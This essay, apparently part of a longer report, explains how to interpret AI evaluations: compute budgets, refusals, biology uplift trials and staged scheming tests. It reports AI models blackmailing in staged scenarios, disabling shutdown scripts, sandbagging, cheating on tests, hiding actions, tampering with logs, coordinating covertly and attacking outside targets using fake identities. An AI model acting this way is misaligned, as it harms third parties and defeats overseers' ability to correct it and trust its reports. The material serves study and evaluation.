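There is better evidence that small computing budgets make models look less capable than they are. One of AISI's larger exercises simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In the suite of shorter tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

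A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI estimates that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. AISI had kept its limit at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold so that it could compare models over time, but it acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. Without the limit, the newest models did so well that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

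Dividing a computing budget among many short runs can also give a different result from spending it on one long run. If a task takes 5 million tokens, no number of 1-million-token attempts is likely to solve it. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* offers evidence for this, as it reports that successful runs at a given task tend to use similar amounts of computing. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten separate runs and counted any success, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On the mathematics problems it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse than with a single long run.

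Larger computing budgets bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points in its hacking tests, so each further gain takes twice as much computing as the last. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance eventually levels off for models from every period it examined, though newer models can use more tokens before it does. It finds no consistent trend in how much models gain per token, while AISI says newer models gain more from extra computing, particularly on hard tasks. The two agree that a budget large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

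In a July review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) suggests that testers can pick a reasonable budget and report a single score if the score barely changes with spending. If the score keeps rising as spending increases, they need a measure that takes spending into account, such as a curve of scores at different budgets.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that tries and fails. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 50 hacking exercises and solves 16 of the other 20. Its score is 32%, even though it solved 80% of the exercises it attempted. The ones it refused may have been harder, so 80% is not a reliable estimate of its ability either.

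Whether evaluators should remove a model's refusals depends on what they are trying to show. Testing with refusals in place helps show what an ordinary user could get from the product, while testing without them shows what might be available to someone who gets past the safeguards, or who steals a copy of the model and retrains it. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. A report should state which version produced each result, since readers could otherwise mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

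A model might also underperform without openly refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. To study it, they build password-locked models, which are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Ordinary prompts can fail to reveal the hidden skill, but fine-tuning can bring it out. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven locked models and found that altering their internal activity while they ran worked about as well as fine-tuning. But researchers had hidden these skills on purpose, so it's uncertain how well either method would work on a model that had learned during ordinary training to underperform.

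### Scoring rules and false successes

The score can still change after the runs are finished. Gringras compared two ways of deciding whether a model had refused a request: a program that searched for typical refusal phrases, and another AI model acting as judge. Using the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In a separate check, a software bug had produced a false gap of 48 points, which Gringras found only by comparing the raw answers with their scores.

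In the most extreme case in 2026, the result depended on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) tried to estimate a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. The model exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task did not allow. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded, partly from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

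Cheating is common in hacking tests as well. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating attempted prohibited shortcuts at least sometimes. Some models searched for published solutions, and others probed systems outside the exercise. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI suspected that training methods have a large influence.

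AISI used another AI model to search the logs for cheating and checked its accuracy against examples that people had identified. The monitor can miss cases, so the rates it found are probably too low. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they did not reliably admit to taking shortcuts and described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut. For its published results, AISI has people review the transcripts, and it says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them.

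An attempt to cheat inflates a model's score only if testers count it as a success. Counting it as a failure may make the score too low, since the model might have solved the task properly had the shortcut not been available. Cheating can also be evidence of a different capability, as in the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The report should describe such a success but leave it out of the test score.

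### When is a score a lower bound?

Evaluators often call a test result a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much and might do more with better elicitation. They reason that an attacker can choose among prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets, and will settle on whichever combination works best. If testers measure one of those set-ups correctly, the attacker's best result must be at least as good as theirs. A scaffold that makes the model worse does not affect the argument, because the attacker need not use it.

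The argument holds only if the attacker could use the set-up and the measured success is genuine.

A hint breaks the first condition if it contains something the attacker would not know. If testers tell a model which file contains a flaw and it finds the flaw in 60% of attempts, the 60% is a lower bound for someone who already knows where to look. For anyone else, the true figure could be far lower. Similarly, if testers remove a model's refusals, its score may be a lower bound for an attacker who has got past the safeguards, but not for an ordinary user. Telling a model whether its answers are correct can also break the condition. McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with such feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker often gets equivalent feedback from the target, but someone following biological instructions may not.

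Undetected cheating and contamination both break the second condition, because the model has not done what its score implies. METR's lowest estimate of 11.3 hours is cautious only if its testers caught nearly all the cheating. A model can also score well by luck. If it succeeds in 4 of 10 runs, its true success rate may be well below 40%, so the lower end of the confidence interval is a safer lower bound than the score itself.

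The argument also fails for propensity. How often a model deceives its users in ordinary use is a typical rate, and testers can push that rate up or down by changing the conditions. In Gringras's results for sycophancy, the same scaffold moved two models' scores in opposite directions by more than 16 points each. Neither the higher nor the lower score for a model is a bound on how it behaves elsewhere.

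When the argument holds, it supports warnings better than reassurance. If a model fairly completes a hacking exercise with a modest computing budget, a larger budget won't make that result less worrying. But a low success rate with a modest budget doesn't rule out a much higher rate with a larger one. In an illustration from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a safety threshold.

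A developer arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a capability therefore needs something closer to an upper bound. It can raise the budget until the score stops rising, try several scaffolds, remove refusals and fine-tune the model on similar tasks. None of these steps rules out a stronger method. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score may level off because of the scaffold or the rules of the test. They used a deliberately simple set-up and describe their own results as a conservative lower bound.

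## Does a high score mean that people could do harm with the model?

Most warnings about AI and biological weapons are about whether a model could help someone with little training do something they could not do without it. A model's own test score doesn't measure this. Biology is a good field for comparing the two because researchers have tested models alone and have also run trials in which people used them. Models now outscore virologists on a written test of laboratory knowledge. In the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with models did no better overall than novices without them, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

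### What a written test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities by early 2025.

That figure ranks the model against experts, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of questions the model answered correctly. The experts averaged only about 22%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). A model could therefore beat nearly all of them and still get most questions wrong. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not consult colleagues or language models. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%,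 according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of the model.

The test leaves out most of what a novice would find hard. Virologists wrote the questions, so someone has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice would have to do that alone, then recognise a wrong answer and carry out a right one by hand. The test's designers also left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes the test as measuring knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam's developer used only the text questions, which make up 107 of the 279 in the full set, so Beam's score is not comparable with scores on the whole test.

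Other tests come closer to practical work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three computer-based tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent outscored the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running one model's code assembled DNA correctly. Automation might therefore replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, although they would still need a robot and the materials.

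### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers recruit people with the relevant level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more talented or motivated than the other. Ideally, the researchers choose the main outcome in advance, and the people who judge the results don't know who could use the model.

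The result means little without the control group. Suppose that 30 out of 100 novices complete a task with a model's help. If 28 out of 100 complete it with a search engine, the model has added almost nothing. If only three out of 100 do, the model has made success ten times as likely.

A trial also needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. When hardly anyone succeeds in either group, even a large relative difference is a difference of only a few people.

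The outcome measured in an uplift study can be anything from a quiz answer to a finished laboratory product. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, with separate results for novices, experts and other groups.

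### The studies of 2023 and 2024

In an early and much-cited exercise in 2023, researchers at MIT had students without scientific training question chatbots in a classroom. The chatbots gave them information that could be misused, but the exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have learned as much from a search engine.

In a 2024 study with a control group, the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (*p* = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams,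 and models from the summer of 2023, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

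That conclusion depended on a correction for the number of comparisons. When researchers test many differences at the usual 5% significance level, some will probably pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten tests would have to pass at 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without its correction, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction had obscured a worrying result.

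Both sides had a point. Picking the one favourable comparison afterwards would have been poor practice. But a correction that prevents false alarms also makes real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed effect may be the more serious error. Researchers can avoid most of this dispute by naming a single main outcome before they collect data.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial from June to August 2025 to measure how LLM assistance affects novices' laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a safe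 virus as a stand-in. They had a laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them.

The 76 people in the control group had only the internet. The other 77 could also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models including o3. The researchers added ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The developers' safety filters were off.

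The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The rates for single tasks come from the public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
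| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was cell culture (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the cell culture difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment creates, and comparing several tasks makes it more likely that at least one difference will reach significance by chance.

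### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

The main result rests on nine people who succeeded, four with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate for novices without models is the control group's 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with models having considerably reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

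Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest some benefit. The group with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison because they decided on the analysis after the trial and it uses easy tasks such as pipetting to help estimate the effect on hard ones.

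The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That is slightly too strong, because the interval includes a doubling, which many people would call substantial.

The trial is much more informative about very large effects. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models would finish the core tasks, and some of them lowered their estimates of the risk in response to the results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The Active Site interval excludes a fivefold effect for these models and novices.

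### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit on computer-based tasks. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, and the second score is above the experts' average. The models alone often scored higher still, so the novices did not make full use of them.

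This study was only partly randomised, though it is often described as a randomised trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds produced the results for six of the eight problem sets, including the virology test. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who could program, to one condition for the long tasks. Some participants had evaluated language models before, which may have made them better at using one than a typical novice.

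Participants with models scored 53.4% on a long virology design task, and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All participants had received the key research paper for the task, so a model had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The overall result is usually quoted as "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But Zhang and colleagues label the interval as an odds ratio, and odds are successes divided by failures. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, about three and a half times the original.

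Odds and probabilities differ more when success is common. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which CSIS cites, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. If 5% of people could do this without a model, about 20% could with one, or four times as many. If half could do it without a model, about 82% could with one, which is less than twice as many. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the odds ratio.

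### Why did the laboratory results differ?

The two 2026 studies don't contradict each other, because writing a good answer and producing a result at the bench are different outcomes. The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Two findings from the Active Site trial fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the participants with models found them less useful as the eight weeks went on.

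But the need for tacit knowledge is a less reliable barrier than it sounds. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not count on inexperience to prevent it.

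Bad advice was another cause. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the cloning task. Part of the task was choosing materials and a method, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

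Many of those 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the practical stage was 41%, about twice the apparent rate. This is an upper estimate of how manageable the practical work was, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

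In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so it's unclear how much participants would have gained from more training in using the models.

### Headlines and abstracts

Coverage of the Active Site trial distorted its results in both directions. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* put a secondary result in the headline and omitted the control group's 55%. A reader could attribute the whole 69% to AI, when the difference between the groups was 14 points and not statistically significant. The article does mention that overall completion did not improve significantly.

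The title of Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis contains the opposite mistake. Its question about why the models "didn't" help novices treats an inconclusive result as proof of no effect, though the wording in the article itself is more careful. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, calls the Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study "two new RCTs" (randomised controlled trials), but the label fits only the first without qualification.

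Promotion of the computer-based study went further than the evidence. Scale Labs, part of the company that led the study, introduced it by saying that years of biology study can "in some cases, be approximated in hours" with a language model. The abstract makes the narrower claim that novices with models beat experts on three of four benchmarks. Both statements omit that the novices' overall accuracy was only about 17%. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post, criticizes coverage that led with the 4.16 figure for the same omission.

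The abstract overstates one finding. It reports that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which may include people who had difficulty but didn't mention it. A journalist who relied on the abstract would have repeated the stronger claim in good faith.

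### Trials by developers

Developers have run their own trials, often with very few people. Zhang and colleagues say earlier trials had about eight to ten participants. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 nonetheless contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards.

In Amazon's far larger trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited training to write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Participants used either a search engine or an unreleased AI model, and some who began without the model later used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. In biology, they rated the model's instructions as at least equal to an expert's for 19% of the plans written with its help. The trial found "material uplift" in the radiological domain but not in biology. After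 Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the threshold in a retest.

A rise in scores counted as "material uplift" only if it was at least 10% of the scale on some measure and statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote new plans with the model and for people who used it to revise old ones. This demanding definition protects against false alarms, but a model could help with new plans and still fall below the threshold because it did little for revisions. The biology result is good evidence against a large, consistent effect on written plans, and weaker evidence against a smaller one. No one carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success were untested judgments.

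Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in 2026 included two biology uplift trials. In the virology trial (*Section 2*), protocols written with the model's help contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, on a catastrophic scenario, the assessors found no plan that was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. The lower failure count suggests that Mythos Preview gives better help than the earlier models. But Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so differences of about one failure may reflect chance or the particular participants.

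### How quickly a trial ages

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. One of the trial's authors notes in the METR post that developers released four new frontier models during it. When the results came out in February 2026, the newest model in the trial was six months old, and most participants' work had relied on older ones.

A stronger model might help novices even if an older one failed to, whereas a clear benefit from an older model would probably carry over to a stronger one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and handle poorly written questions better. They checked the models' advice but didn't run a new trial, so we still don't know how much more a novice would achieve in the laboratory.

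The trial's control group will stay useful for longer. It gives researchers a measured success rate for novices without AI, which experts previously had to guess, and they can use that rate to plan larger or longer trials. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial shows that a released model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them, but only if it still controls the model. A company can't withdraw a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) once it has published them, so for those models the evidence has to come before the release.

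## What do staged scenarios of blackmail and scheming show?

Staged scenarios of blackmail or sabotage usually measure propensity, which is whether a model misbehaves when testers give it the opportunity. AISI calls measuring propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what models can do. Any current model can write a threatening email, so a blackmail test reveals little about capability, and a model's intention is harder to establish than its conduct. News stories still often present the results as evidence of a new capability or a hostile intention.

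In most of these scenarios, researchers assign the model a goal, then introduce a threat to the goal or to the model's continued operation. They make a harmful response available and leave few harmless ones that would work. The model usually acts through simulated tools, such as an email account, so no one gets hurt.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic published the best-known scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In it, a model managed email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

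The researchers then varied the scenario. When nothing threatened the models or conflicted with their goals, they did not blackmail anyone. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict helped cause the behaviour. Instructions not to harm people or exploit personal information lowered the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Staged scenarios are much weaker evidence about ordinary use. The 96% is the rate of blackmail across repeated runs of one scenario that left the model few other options. Anthropic had described an earlier version in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and reported that the model preferred to plead with decision-makers by email when it had more options. The BBC's headline about that version said that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed. The article mentioned the lack of alternatives, but someone who read only the headline could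 mistake a result from one contrived situation for the system's usual behavior.

Researchers also choose which scenarios to publish. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented situations, simulated them, and revised them until they found a compelling failure. They then ran the scenario 20 times with each model. In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that its managers insisted on running. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did.

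A result of 11 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%. The researchers also developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different scenario might have elicited the behavior from a different model. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They add that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to its current models.

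Other staged tests have found no misbehavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. That result also depends on which scenarios they chose.

### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for another problem would shut down the computer. They could disable the shutdown script, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven.

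A Live Science headline reported that OpenAI's model was explicitly told to shut down and refused. This did happen in some runs, but the model allowed the shutdown in 93 of the 100 runs that included the explicit instruction. "Refused" also suggests that the model wanted to survive, which the test did not establish.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation for Palisade's results. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the two researchers added that the shutdown took priority, the models complied every time. The models' written reasoning was also mostly about completing the task.

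Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, though possibly not all of it. Palisade later tested more models and prompts for *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), and reported that some models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when told explicitly not to. The rate depended heavily on the wording. Ambiguity is itself a safety problem, because people often give unclear instructions and an off switch needs to work anyway.

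### Lessons from ape language

A test of scheming is harder to interpret than a test of shutdown, because scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, say the methods need to improve because the risk of scheming is serious.

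A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments without working out how often suitable combinations would appear by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published these findings, funding for the field collapsed.

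Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of hypotheses and control conditions. People repeated the TaskRabbit episode, for example, without mentioning how much the researchers had helped. Many studies show only that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour, which random variation or ordinary mistakes could also explain. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

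Summerfield and colleagues also object that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. If researchers tell a model to pursue its goal at all costs and then show it a harmful way to do so, the model may simply be following instructions. They suggest using a harmless story with the same structure. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert, and told that another is better, might switch between the two. No one would call that a threat to humanity, though the model faces the same conflict between instructions as in some shutdown tests.

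The dessert comparison would show whether the conflict alone produces inconsistent behaviour. It wouldn't make the shutdown result harmless, since a safe model should treat disabling an off switch very differently from changing its mind about a dessert. The complaint about missing controls applies only partly to the blackmail experiments, because Anthropic tested what happened when it removed the threat and the conflict.

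Finally, they criticise the use of words such as "willing", "understand" and "pretending", which attribute human motives to models. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone offstage.

### When one example is enough

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who contributed to several of the criticised studies, welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it. He argued that studies of propensity need a control condition, because researchers can make a model do almost anything by instructing it to, but that a single demonstration can be enough to show capability if the conduct is too sophisticated to be an accident.

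Controls matter least in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system fail. Red-teaming tests a universal claim, such as "this model always follows its developer's rules", and one genuine violation refutes it, however unusual the circumstances. Hubinger puts the blackmail experiments in this category. He objects to the suggestion that Anthropic had merely "admitted" in supplementary material that the scenario was contrived, since the company had prominently presented the work as a stress test.

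His argument justifies the claim that such behavior exists. A company cannot say that its model never resorts to blackmail after the model has done so in a test. But the argument does not justify using 96% as an estimate of how models generally behave under threat, though readers are likely to understand the number that way. Such an estimate would require the controls and more natural scenarios that the critics demand.

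Hubinger rejects the criticism of mental language. He argues that avoiding it would make papers harder to understand without improving the science, and that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what those characters believe and want. The default assistant matters most for safety because it is the character people usually deal with. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs, since deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something the deceiver does not believe.

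Describing a model in mental terms is useful when it leads to predictions that researchers can check. For example, if a model disables a shutdown script because it "wants to survive", it should still do so when its task is already finished or when it is told that shutdown takes priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the second prediction and found that the model did not disable the script.

### When a model recognises the test

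A model that recognises it is in a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would, depending on what it has recognised. If it thinks the people in the scenario are simulated, it may attack them more readily because no one would be harmed, and the test would overestimate how often it attacks real people. If it suspects that researchers are checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test would underestimate the danger.

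Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that some staged results may be too low, although the comparison does not prove that suspecting a test caused the lower rate.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, offer a way to work out which claims survive this problem. They define the evaluation differential as

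ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions and *P*<sub>D</sub> is the rate under conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer will accept a rate of up to 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The model has passed the test but is well over the limit.

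| Claim | Effect of a known differential |
|---|---|
| The model did this in the test | Still holds |
| The model does this in 5% of real cases | Weaker, because the real rate may be higher or lower |
| The real rate is below the safety limit | May be false even though the test result is below the limit |

Running the same test more times does not solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models that each behave badly half the time on average, across a mixture of test-like and ordinary conditions. One behaves badly in every test and never in ordinary use, while the other behaves badly half the time in both. The overall average is the same for both models, so researchers have to measure the two conditions separately.

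This concern has some experimental support. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, trained models not to scheme. The models then behaved covertly less often in tests, but they also became more aware that they were being tested. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about this, covert behaviour increased again, so at least part of the improvement depended on the models recognising the test.

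A test can measure the rate of blackmail in ordinary use only if it imitates ordinary use convincingly, and a scenario built around an affair and a shutdown deadline may have no everyday equivalent. If it has none, Vishwarupe and colleagues would call a claim about real use undetermined, which fairly describes claims based on the 2025 blackmail rates.

### Two real incidents

In July 2026, models attacked real targets in two incidents that researchers had not staged to tempt them. One was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI for a report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13.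 They found a general way to cheat on their test, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs.

This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate and try to conceal their actions without anyone writing a story to encourage it. As an independent account, it is incomplete because OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only those seven days, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reports also differ on the number of agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to "thousands", though it may be counting over a different period.

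The other incident happened at AISI, which was testing seven models on simulated hacking challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

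AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt left the agent with no apparent way to solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate applies only to these unusual conditions.

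Headline writers tended to dramatize the events. The text of Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* is more careful than its title and includes AISI's statement that nothing clearly indicates similar activity outside testing. The title of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) attributes cruelty to the model. By contrast, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the testers. The testers did create the conditions, but they did not tell the model to deceive anyone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended.

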